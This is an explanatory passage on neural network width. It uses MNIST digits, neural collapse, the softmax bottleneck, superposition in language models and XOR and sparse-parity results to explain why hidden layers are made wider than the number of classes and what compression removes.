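# Why hidden layers are made much wider than the number of output classes, and what happens when the network is later compressed

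## What sets the number of hidden units, and what sets the number of outputs?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scan of a handwritten digit, to one of K categories, or classes. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on examples that people have labelled. The number of units in a layer is the layer's width. The last layer, the output layer, has one unit per class. Designers usually make the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, much wider. A network with ten outputs often has hidden layers of hundreds or thousands of units. Engineers often cut such networks down after training, which raises the question of why they built them so wide.

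### From pixels to a choice

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits. *SPreV* (2025) describes its 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which vary considerably in writing style, stroke thickness and orientation. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is 784 numbers. *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* (2026), a paper on specialised hardware, uses a typical small network for the task, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units, and 10 outputs for the digits 0 to 9.

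Write x for the list of pixel values. Hidden unit i has one weight for each pixel, the list uᵢ, and a constant bᵢ, its bias. It computes

zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where uᵢ·x means "multiply each pixel by its weight and add everything up". The max(0, …) step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it turns every negative sum into zero. A hidden unit therefore works as a crude detector, with a positive output when the ink falls in the right places and zero otherwise. Each output unit then takes its own weighted sum of the detectors' values, which is the score for its class, and the class with the largest score is the network's answer. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, write the whole thing in one line as f(x) = V[Ux]₊, leaving out the biases because there are so few of them. U is a table with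 one row per hidden unit, V is a table with one row per class, and the little plus sign stands for ReLU. Without ReLU the two tables would multiply out into a single table, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

The task sets the number of outputs: V needs K rows because the user wants one score for each possible answer. The width of the hidden layer, h, appears only as the number of rows of U and columns of V. The multiplication works whether h is 1 or 1,000,000, so the designer has to choose h on other grounds.

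### Why the number of classes says little about the hidden layer

Warren Sarle's neural network FAQ, from around 2001, lists eight things that the best number of hidden units depends on. The numbers of inputs and outputs are together one item on the list. The others include the number of training examples, the noise in the labels, the complexity of the classification and the training algorithm.

The shape of the boundaries between classes drives the width of the hidden layers, as two of Sarle's examples show. In one, the input is a position (X, Y) on a chessboard, and the class is the square that contains it. There are 64 classes, but the network needs no hidden units. The square with centre (a, b) gets the score 2aX + 2bY − a² − b², which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the nearest centre always has the largest score. In the other example, the points lie along two interleaved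 spirals, and the network must say which spiral a point belongs to. This single yes-or-no question takes about 50 hidden units of an older, S-shaped kind, and closer to 100 in many programs. The number of classes does limit how narrow the last hidden layer, of width d, can be, but the chessboard example, where two numbers are enough to separate 64 classes, suggests that the limit is low.

Handwritten digits are a milder case of the spirals. Some people write 7 as two strokes, and others, across much of Europe, add a short horizontal bar through the stem. Both versions are labelled "7". In a network with no hidden layer, the score for 7 has exactly one weight for each pixel. A positive weight on the pixels under the crossbar raises the score of crossed sevens relative to plain ones, and a negative weight does the reverse. A weight of zero ignores the bar, but other digits have ink in the middle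 too, so the bar will still raise their scores and may tip a crossed seven into the wrong class. With a hidden layer, one unit can respond to the plain shape and another to the shape with a bar, and both can add to the score for 7. Groups like these within a class, which the labels do not name, are the class's sub-structure.

Scurll (2021), in *Measuring inter-cluster similarities with Alpha Shape TRIangulation in loCal Subspaces (ASTRICS)*, grouped 20,000 MNIST images by pixel similarity, without using the labels. Only one of the 200 initial groups strongly represented sevens with a crossbar. When the method merged these groups into 22 larger ones, the crossed sevens were grouped with images of 2. Most of the 22 groups corresponded to a digit in a particular style, chiefly upright or italic, but upright fours and nines shared a group. Measured in pixels, then, the differences between styles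 of one digit are large compared with the differences between digits, and a network has to overcome this to classify the digits. Because the clustering used raw pixels, it does not show what a trained network does.

Sub-structure can also be continuous. *DRtool* (2025) examined two clusters of ones, upright and slanted, and found that the slant changed gradually from one cluster to the other, with a single peak at the upright end. A layer may need several units to cover such a range.

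A designer could instead handle sub-structure in the output layer. Princeton University's course note *Subclasses* suggests building a classifier with 52 outputs for upper- and lower-case letters, then merging each pair to get back to 26, so even K is not entirely fixed. Similarly, Hinton, Revow and Dayan (1994), in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, used several models of each digit to capture different styles of writing. This approach requires finding the subclasses first, by eye or by clustering, whereas a network with a hidden layer can keep K outputs and learn the subclasses during training.

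A low overall error can hide poor performance on some kinds of image within a class. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports that models trained on broad labels often perform very unevenly across the unlabelled subclasses within those labels, a problem known as hidden stratification. If crossed sevens made up one image in a hundred, a network that misread all of them would lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

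### Counting the weights

Widening the hidden layer adds many parameters. In the digit network, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights, one bias, and 10 outgoing weights, one to each output, for a total of 795 parameters. The output layer adds 10 biases, so a network with h hidden units has 795h + 10 parameters.

| Hidden units (h) | Hidden layer | Output layer | Total weights and biases | Per training image |
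|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,850 | 110 | 7,960 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 100,480 | 1,290 | 101,770 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 200,960 | 2,570 | 203,530 | 3.4 |

Nearly all of the network's parameters sit between the pixels and the hidden layer, and only about one per cent belong to the ten outputs. With 10 hidden units there are more than seven training images per parameter, and from 76 units upward there are more parameters than images. An over-parameterised network has more weights, or more units, than it needs to fit its training data. Comparing the parameter total with the 60,000 training images is only a quick proxy for that. Each image has ten target values, one per output, so a stricter test would compare the total with 600,000, which the network passes at 755 units. The choice of comparison hardly matters for modern networks, because their parameters often outnumber the training examples by several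 orders of magnitude, as Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) note in *Frivolous Units*.

### The classical worry

Training error is the share of training examples a network gets wrong. Test error is the share of unseen examples it gets wrong, and it is the one that matters to a user. A network with low test error generalises well. To measure test error, people keep some labelled images out of training. TensorFlow's *Multilayer perceptrons for digit recognition with Core APIs*, a programming guide, trains on 50,000 of the MNIST images, uses another 10,000 to check progress during training, and saves the 10,000 test images for a final estimate.

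The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch of images (128 in the TensorFlow guide), computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the error on that batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through 50,000 images takes about 390 such steps, and training usually runs for many passes. In practice, SGD reduces a smooth stand-in for the error, because a plain count of mistakes does not change when a weight moves slightly.

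A network with too many weights can overfit. If it is flexible enough to reproduce any labels attached to the training images, even random ones, then a perfect training score is poor evidence that it has learned anything about digits, because it could have got the same score by memorising. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out how statistical learning theory makes this worry exact. The theory considers every function the network could compute under any setting of its weights, and how large a training sample must be for training error and true error to be close for all of those functions at once. The required size depends on the capacity of the whole collection, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. For neural networks, capacity goes with the number of weights, and more capacity means a weaker guarantee. With too little capacity,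 however, even the best available function is a poor one, and the network underfits. The classical curve of test error against model size is therefore U-shaped.

The theory gives only an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. For a very large network, this limit becomes so loose that it rules nothing out, but that does not prove the network will do badly.

Practitioners nevertheless turned the worry into rules, which disagree with each other. Sarle quotes a typical recommendation that a network have no more than one weight for every 30 training examples. On MNIST that allows 2,000 weights, enough for two hidden units. Heaton Research (2017) still listed a rule that the hidden layer should have two-thirds as many units as the input layer, plus the number of outputs. That gives about 533 units and some 424,000 parameters, over two hundred times as many as the first rule allows.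 Sarle called rules based on layer sizes "nonsense" because they ignore the amount of data, the noise and the difficulty of the problem, and considered the one-in-thirty rule a crude approximation at best.

Regularisation also made it possible to keep a large network and guard against overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so every weight shrinks a little at each step unless the gradient from the data offsets this. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-back images stops falling. The one-in-thirty rule was never meant for networks that use regularisation. Sarle wrote that with early stopping there seemed to be no upper limit on the number of hidden units apart from computer time and memory. He also cited experiments from the 1990s in which oversized networks had lower training and test error because SGD found good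 weights more easily. The classical expectation therefore had known exceptions well before deep learning became popular. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalises the idea behind such penalties, which is to keep a very flexible model and give it a soft preference for some solutions without ruling any out.

Surprisingly, Neyshabur and colleagues found that, without weight decay or early stopping, test error kept falling as they widened networks that already fitted all their training data. In other experiments, test error first rises and then falls again as the model grows. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts this pattern, known as double descent, with the classical U-shaped curve.

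### Making a trained network smaller

Even if wide networks work well, their size makes them inconvenient to store and to run on a phone. Casper and colleagues list four families of compression methods: pruning, quantisation, distillation and low-rank factorisation, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and the fraction that are zero is the network's sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the 128-unit digit network would keep about 10,000 of its weights, but its weight tables would keep the same shape, so it would run faster only if the software or hardware could skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole units, channels or layers. Removing 64 of the 128 units deletes 795 parameters per unit and leaves a smaller, ordinary network with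 50,890 parameters.

Quantisation keeps the same number of weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the 128-unit network from about 407 kilobytes to about 102, but rounds every weight to one of 256 values.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the output scores of a larger one, the teacher. The scores carry more information than the labels because they also show which wrong answers came close. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, tested this on MNIST with the digits grouped into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A student trained on the labels alone had a test error of 1.57%. With a teacher whose test error was 0.73%, the student's error fell to 1.23%, and it fell to 0.93% when the teacher's outputs divided each class into five finer groups.

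Distillation trains a new network, whereas pruning cuts down the existing one. The common argument for building wide and pruning later is, first, that a wide early layer helps a network find sub-structure that a narrow layer would miss, such as the crossbar on a seven, and second, that the surplus units can be removed after training with little effect on performance. Casper and colleagues give the second claim some initial support. As they widened a network, the number of units they could delete with little effect on the output grew faster than the network itself. But either claim could be false even if the other is true. Wide networks might generalise well for reasons unrelated to sub-structure, and pruning might delete the units that respond to crossed sevens while barely changing the overall test error.

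## How wide must the last hidden layer be for a given number of classes?

The number of classes can directly constrain only d, the width of the last hidden layer, because the output units take input only from that layer. The chessboard example suggested that the minimum width is small. Geometry shows how small it is and what a designer gives up by going near it.

### Ten classes on a circle

For each input, the last hidden layer produces a list of d numbers, z, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Output unit k has its own list of d weights, vₖ, and its score is vₖ·z plus a bias, which can be left out for now. Suppose d = 2, the K weight lists are spaced 360/K degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, and the earlier layers have learned to send every image of class k to the point z = vₖ. The score for any class is then the cosine of the angle between its weights and vₖ. This is 1 for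 the right class and less than 1 for every other class, so the right class has the highest score no matter how many classes there are.

The margin, which is the lead of the right class over the runner-up, shrinks as K grows. The runners-up are the two neighbours on the circle, so the margin is 1 − cos(360°/K). This is about 0.19 for 10 classes and about 0.002 for 100, a roughly hundredfold drop.

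A thin margin makes a classifier more likely to mislabel unseen images, which never land exactly where the training images did. With 10 classes on a circle, a point can drift by 0.31 in the worst direction before a neighbouring class scores higher, but with 100 classes it can drift by only 0.03. Training also becomes harder. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. To make the right class about 150 times as probable as its neighbour, the two scores must differ by 5. With 100 classes, the network would have to scale up its scores some 2,500 times to reach that difference. This requires very large weights or activations, and weight decay works against both.

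### One direction per class, less one

More units give the classes more directions in which to spread. The best arrangement puts every pair of weight lists at the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). No arrangement can do better, because the sum of K lists of length 1 has a squared length of K + K(K − 1)c, where c is the average cosine over all pairs. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(K − 1), however many dimensions there are.

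The resulting shape is a regular simplex. Two classes sit at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each additional class needs one more dimension, so K classes need K − 1 units. The margin is K/(K − 1), which is 1.11 for ten classes, and units beyond K − 1 cannot raise it. A compromise is to place two classes at opposite ends of each axis, which needs only K/2 units.

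| Arrangement | Units needed | Margin, 10 classes | Margin, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Two ends of each axis | K/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplex | K − 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Five units therefore give ten classes 90% of the largest possible margin, and nine give them all of it. (Units with ReLU cannot output negative numbers, but the network can shift the whole arrangement into positive territory and cancel the shift with the biases.)

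### Neural collapse

Real networks come close to the simplex without being explicitly trained to. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image network on seven standard datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They kept training long after the training error had effectively reached zero. The loss, the smooth function that training minimizes in place of the error, is still above zero at that point because softmax never gives the right class a probability of exactly 1, so SGD keeps changing the weights.

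Four things happened together in this late phase. The activations of the training images in each class moved closer to their class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, moved towards the simplex, with equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between each pair. The weights of each output unit lined up with the average of its class. The network's prediction came to match the class whose average was nearest. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. Once it is complete, the K class averages span exactly K − 1 dimensions, so full collapse cannot occur in a layer with fewer than K − 1 units.

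Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explained why training arrives at a simplex. Their simplified model treats the activations of the last hidden layer as free variables, as if the earlier layers could send any training image to any point, and adds weight decay. With equal numbers of images in each class and d at least K, they proved that every best solution is a simplex. When d is greater than K, they also proved that there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck. On real networks, three quite different training algorithms all led to collapse.

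### Setting d equal to K

If the last hidden layer ends up using only K − 1 directions for K classes, most of the units in a wide layer are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues tested this by cutting the last hidden layer of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, from 512 units to 10 and training the network on MNIST. They did the same with a modified ResNet50, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training and test accuracy stayed on par with the wide versions, with 20.70% fewer parameters for ResNet18 and 4.45% fewer for ResNet50.

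Almost all of that saving came from the weights leading into the last hidden layer. In ResNet18 these form a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image, with 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights, or about 2.4 million of the network's 11 million. The output layer has only 512 × 10 weights and 10 biases. With many classes, though, the output layer can hold a large share of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues also found, on the same two datasets, that they could fix the output weights as a simplex instead of training them, with no loss of accuracy. By their count, doing this for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would remove 8% of the trainable parameters of ResNet50 and 53% of those of ShuffleNet, a much smaller network.

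The result comes from only two datasets with ten classes each, but it agrees with the geometry. A small number of classes is no reason to make the last hidden layer very wide, so the reasons for doing so must come from the earlier layers and from the effect of width on training.

The simplex argument assumes that the earlier layers can map the images to the right points. In the digit network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, the last hidden layer is also the first. Its units take raw pixels as input, so nine of them would have to detect the strokes and separate the classes at once. The argument doesn't show that they could. Width also mattered in another experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained four-layer networks of several widths. The wider networks reached a lower training error and collapsed more completely, while the narrower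 ones lacked the capacity to arrange the images as neatly.

Collapse on random labels also shows that collapse alone is no sign of a good classifier, since those labels contain no pattern to learn. Papyan and colleagues had linked collapse to better generalisation, and in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy rose between the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error and the last epoch. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet one network fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. Zhu and colleagues found that their three training algorithms all produced collapse but gave clearly different test accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 that collapses on the CIFAR-10 training images does not collapse on the test images.

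Some researchers doubt the pattern. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspecting these layers in deep networks, and the corresponding area of the visual cortex, does not support the collapse hypothesis. Part of the disagreement may be about degree. Papyan and colleagues describe collapse as a limit that training approaches, so at any finite point some variation within each class remains, including traces of sub-structure. The d = K result holds either way because it is based on measured test accuracy.

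### More classes than units

A language model is also a classifier. It scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next in the text, so K is the size of the vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta in three sizes, all with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, has a width of 4,096, and the two larger ones have widths of 8,192 and 16,384. All three are too narrow for the simplex, since even the largest has about eight tokens for every unit. Width also quadruples across the family while K stays the same, so K cannot determine the width.

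Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the simplex when K is greater than d + 1. They fix every weight vector and activation vector at length 1 and multiply the scores by a constant before the softmax. As the constant grows, the best arrangement becomes the one that keeps each class as far as possible from the region spanned by all the others. For d = 2 this is the evenly spaced circle, and for K up to d + 1 it is the simplex. A ResNet18 trained on 100 classes with ten units in its last hidden layer came close to the predicted arrangement.

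They also bounded the necessary width, which for a chosen separation ρ and K classes grows roughly in proportion to log(K²/ρ). Squaring the number of classes, say from 1,000 to a million, only about doubles the width. When they narrowed the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell slowly at first, and its curve closely followed that of the best possible separation.

In a narrow layer, unlike in the simplex, some pairs of classes are closer together than others. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with d = 2 on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and in all five runs it placed cats next to dogs. When they forced cats and dogs to opposite sides of the circle, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two layouts.

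### The softmax bottleneck

So far we have required only that the right class score highest. Many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, so a language model must also give each of them a suitable probability. This requires a much larger d.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, stated it as a problem about tables. Let A be a table with one row for every possible context, one column for every token, and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. The model's own table of scores is the product of a table of activations, with d columns, and a table of output weights, also with d columns. Such a product has rank at most d, meaning that its rows are all combinations of at most d basic rows. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, and this freedom can change the rank by no more than 1. It follows that if

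d < rank(A) − 1

then the model gets the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are. In the other direction, if d is at least the smallest rank that such row shifts can produce, sufficiently powerful earlier layers can match every probability exactly.

Whether this matters depends on the rank of A for real language, which nobody can measure because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high, partly because the next word depends on context in very particular ways. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but seldom does in a textbook on American history. They also built a model that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard benchmark its perplexity was 54.4, against 57.3 for the comparable earlier model, with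 slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is left choosing among, so lower is better.) This is decent support for the hypothesis in the small recurrent networks of 2017, when widths of a few hundred were normal, but it doesn't show how much a model with 4,096 units loses.

A more serious possibility is that a token could never score highest, whatever the input. Suppose d = 2, and the weights of three tokens form a triangle with those of a fourth inside it. The fourth token's weights are then a weighted average of the other three, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores and can never exceed the largest of them. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 published models for such tokens. They found none in 7 language models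 and some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all the tokens they found were rare fragments or garbled characters. With 10,000 classes and random output weights, they expected no unreachable class once d passes about 30. The models they searched date from 2022 or before and had vocabularies in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Today's models are usually much wider, which ought to make the problem rarer.

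### Why language models gain from width anyway

If a few dozen units are enough to make every token reachable, there must be some other benefit to using thousands. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes it to reduced crowding. A layer with d units can represent at most d features in mutually perpendicular directions. It can represent many more if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition, but then each feature interferes slightly with the others.

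Liu and colleagues isolate this problem in a toy model. Each input is a list of up to 10,240 features, most of them zero, and some features are nonzero far more often than others. The model compresses the list into d numbers, with d from 8 to 1,024, then reconstructs it with a ReLU layer that reuses the same weights. The loss is the squared reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues could choose between two regimes by changing the weight decay.

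Under weak superposition, the model gives each of the most frequent features its own direction, without interference, and drops the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the dropped features, and how fast it falls as the layer gets wider depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, and there are far more features than units, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

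Under strong superposition, which they produced by pulling the weight list of every feature towards length 1, the model represents all the features with overlaps. When one feature is active, the reconstruction of every other feature picks up a false signal proportional to their overlap, and the squared error goes with the square of the overlap. For n lists of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the largest overlap is at least

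√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

which is close to √(1/d) when n is much larger than d. Squared, that gives a loss proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. With n = d + 1 the same formula gives 1/d, the size of the cosine in the simplex, so neural collapse and superposition are two ends of one packing problem. The measured loss fell as d to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. The rule failed only when the frequencies were strongly skewed towards a few common features.

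Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the output weights of different tokens overlapped, and that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. They also measured the models' loss on four collections of text and fitted it as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α. The constant is included because no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

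The agreement is striking for such a simple model, but it does not yet prove the mechanism. Liu and colleagues did not solve the toy model mathematically, and it leaves out the transformer layers, the part of a language model that processes context. In the real families, the wider models also have more layers and more parameters, so a fit of loss against width combines the effects of all three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses from width and depth shrink at similar rates because developers keep the two in balance. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where they see developers mainly adding layers. Llama 3 does not fit that description well, since its width doubled from 70 to 405 billion parameters while its number of layers rose by 58%, from 80 to 126. Separating the effects of width and depth would require models with the same depth and different widths,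 trained on the same text.

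## How does a wide first layer help a network find structure that the labels do not name?

The early layers have to detect patterns that the labels do not name, such as the crossbar on a seven, and training has to build these detectors from random starting weights. One explanation for width is that a wide layer starts with more random detectors, so it is more likely to contain a few that training can improve. Researchers have worked this out in detail on small artificial problems, where they can follow every weight, but there is less evidence from real images.

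### Two clusters in each class

*Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2018) starts with the XOR problem, which a network with no hidden layer cannot solve. The input is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1. If the two numbers are equal, the input belongs to the positive class, and if they differ, to the negative class. Each class therefore has two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the positive class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the negative class. Both kinds of positive input get the same label, just as a 7 gets the same label with or without a crossbar.

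The network has 2k hidden units with ReLU. Half of them are positive units, which add to the score, and half are negative units, which subtract from it:

N(x) = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, uᵢ·x)

Each sum runs over k units, and the network classifies x as positive when N(x) is above zero. Training changes only the weights w and u. The smallest network that can solve the task has two hidden units (k = 2), one for each cluster.

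Brutzkus and Globerson train on all four points with the hinge loss, which is zero once a point's score is on the right side of zero by at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. If the point (1, 1) still has a loss, a step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of (1, 1) to the weights of every positive unit that responds to it. If a positive unit's weighted sum for (1, 1) is negative, that point doesn't change the unit's weights, because ReLU outputs zero and would still output zero after a tiny change in the weights. A unit can therefore learn a cluster only if it already responds to that cluster.

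Since (−1, −1) is the opposite of (1, 1), a positive unit responds to one of them and not to the other. The random starting weights determine which one, with equal probability. If all k positive units start out responding to the same cluster, none of them will ever learn the other. The score of that other cluster can then never rise above zero, because only the negative units can respond to it, and they subtract from the score.

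The chance of this follows from counting. All k positive units land on the first cluster with probability 2^(−k), and all land on the second with the same probability, so the positive class misses a cluster with probability 2^(1−k). The same holds independently for the negative class. The probability that at least one of the four clusters is missed is therefore

1 − (1 − 2^(1−k))²

| Units per sign (k) | Hidden units | One given class misses a cluster | Either class misses a cluster |
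|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 8 | 16 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

Brutzkus and Globerson prove that when k = 2, which gives the network exactly enough units, gradient descent gets at least one of the four points wrong with probability at least 75%. The other rows extend their argument. A network four times that size fails about once in 64 attempts. They also prove that for k above 16, training reaches zero loss with probability above 99.7%.

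### Many units, few directions

Some of the surplus units learn the same thing. If a positive unit responds to (1, 1) at the start of training, every step adds a little of (1, 1) to its weights as long as the score of (1, 1) is too low. The weights therefore grow steadily in that direction.

The same unit also responds to one of the negative clusters, say (1, −1). Its output there has the wrong sign, so the step subtracts a little of (1, −1) from its weights. The starting weights are much smaller than one step, so the unit stops responding to (1, −1) and responds to (−1, 1) instead. The next step pushes it back. The weights keep moving back and forth along this axis by no more than about one step, while the growth along (1, 1) continues.

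By the end of training, all the units that started on the side of (1, 1) point in nearly the same direction. A network with 100 hidden units ends up with about four directions and many near-copies of each, so the extra copies are good candidates for later removal. The classical worry about overfitting is also weaker here, because near-copies add weights without adding much flexibility.

### Zero training error with a pattern missing

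In the XOR problem the network trains on every possible input, so a missed cluster causes a training error. To study unseen inputs, Brutzkus and Globerson turn XOR into a detection task. The input is now a string of pairs, and it is in the positive class if any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Each hidden unit scans all the pairs and keeps its largest response, and four hidden units are still enough.

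Suppose every positive training example happens to contain both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A network that detects only (1, 1) then classifies all of them correctly, so fitting these examples doesn't require it to learn anything else. It will fail on a new input whose only matching pair is (−1, −1). Something similar could happen with digits if a second pattern usually accompanied the crossbar in the training images.

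On training sets of this kind, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that a network with k = 2 has at least a 69% chance of reaching zero training error while misclassifying every input of some particular type. With k of 120 or more, the network has a chance above 99% of reaching zero training error and classifying every possible input correctly. Their proofs don't cover the sizes in between, but they also ran simulations with 4 to 200 hidden units, using 12 training examples and 100 runs per size. Of the 100 networks with four hidden units, 62 reached zero training error, compared with 94 of the 100 with eight. Among the runs that reached zero training error, wider networks still had lower test error.

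Width causes this gap by changing which of the perfect fits gradient descent finds. Classical capacity cannot explain it, because the output of these networks depends only on which of the four patterns appear in the input. There are only 15 non-empty combinations, so a network of any width can fit arbitrary labels to at most 15 inputs.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the data. When 98% of the examples in each class contain every pattern possible for that class, the wide network needs only two training examples to get its test error below 0.5% with 95% confidence, while the four-unit network needs at least 129. When the share is 70% or lower, the theorem does not guarantee a gap.

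Brutzkus and Globerson also looked for the same effects on MNIST, using a network whose first layer slides 3 × 3 filters over the image. They trained one with 120 filters on 6,000 images and sorted the filters into four groups. Most filters lay much closer to the centre of their group than random filters did. They then set the filters of a four-filter network to the four group centres and trained only the output layer and the filters' biases. This network nearly matched the one with 120 filters and beat a four-filter network trained in the ordinary way from random weights. Four filters were therefore enough, but training from random weights was less likely to find good ones.

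The MNIST check has limited bearing on crossed sevens. A 3 × 3 filter can detect a short edge but not a whole digit shape. The clusters in the XOR problem are also exact opposites, whereas a crossed and a plain seven share most of their ink. A random unit that responds to one will usually respond to the other, so the network will probably have some units that respond to crossed sevens. It is harder to get units that respond to the bar itself.

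### Width as a parallel search

The counting argument also applies to rarer patterns, since each unit in a wide layer is another chance to find one. If a random unit has probability p of being a useful starting point for some pattern, the chance that a layer of h units has no such unit is (1 − p)^h. For p = 1%, that chance is 90% with 10 units, 28% with 128, and nearly zero with 1,000.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this using sparse parity, a version of XOR with more inputs. The problem is like a light bulb with n switches, only q of which affect it. Flipping any one of those q switches changes whether the bulb is on. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches matter.

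With 50 switches and three that matter, there are 19,600 possible trios. Each example gives one bit of information, so in principle about 15 examples could identify the right trio. The difficulty is computational, because the bulb is on half the time whatever the setting of any one or two of the three switches. The data look random until the learner considers all three together. When some of the labels are wrong, no known method is much faster than trying every trio.

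Edelman and colleagues adapt a known lower bound to neural networks. For gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients to have a given chance of success on every possible set of switches, the quantity

(parameters × training steps × examples) ÷ (chance of success)

must exceed roughly half the number of possible sets. A designer can therefore pay for the search with a bigger network, longer training or more data, or accept a lower chance of success and try again.

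They then show that a wider network can learn from fewer examples. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen switches and 0 on the rest. A unit is lucky if those s switches include all q that matter, which happens with probability of about (s/n)^q. A lucky unit has fewer irrelevant switches to rule out, so the number of examples it needs for this step grows as s^(q−1) rather than n^(q−1). In their theorem, which covers even values of q and values of s that are not too small, the required width is proportional to (n/s)^q and the number of examples to s^(q−1) n² log n. With four relevant switches, halving s requires 16 times as many units but only an eighth as many examples.

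Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units on datasets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples, about 200,000 runs in all. Their main chart shows how many of 50 runs succeeded for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, succeeded more often at a fixed dataset size, and needed fewer training steps. Narrow networks sometimes did worse with more data, but this effect disappeared at larger widths.

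The theorem assumes that each unit starts with only a few non-zero weights, whereas ordinary networks start with small random weights on every input. Edelman and colleagues could not prove the same trade-off for ordinary starting weights, but their experiments with those weights gave similar results.

Edelman and colleagues also tested 16 real classification tasks on tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, as in a spreadsheet. Neural networks often do worse than decision-tree methods on such data, partly because many columns are irrelevant, which is also what makes sparse parity hard. Test performance improved almost steadily with width, including on heavily reduced datasets, and on some tasks the best networks beat a tuned random forest (a method that averages many decision trees). Starting with few non-zero weights also helped on some tasks. They call these results preliminary.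 The results are consistent with a parallel search, but width could help on tabular data for other reasons.

### What a network keeps when its labels are too coarse

A network cannot solve sparse parity or XOR without finding the hidden structure, but real labels are less demanding. A network that only has to classify digits could in principle discard the difference between crossed and plain sevens. Neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point, suggests that it would do so.

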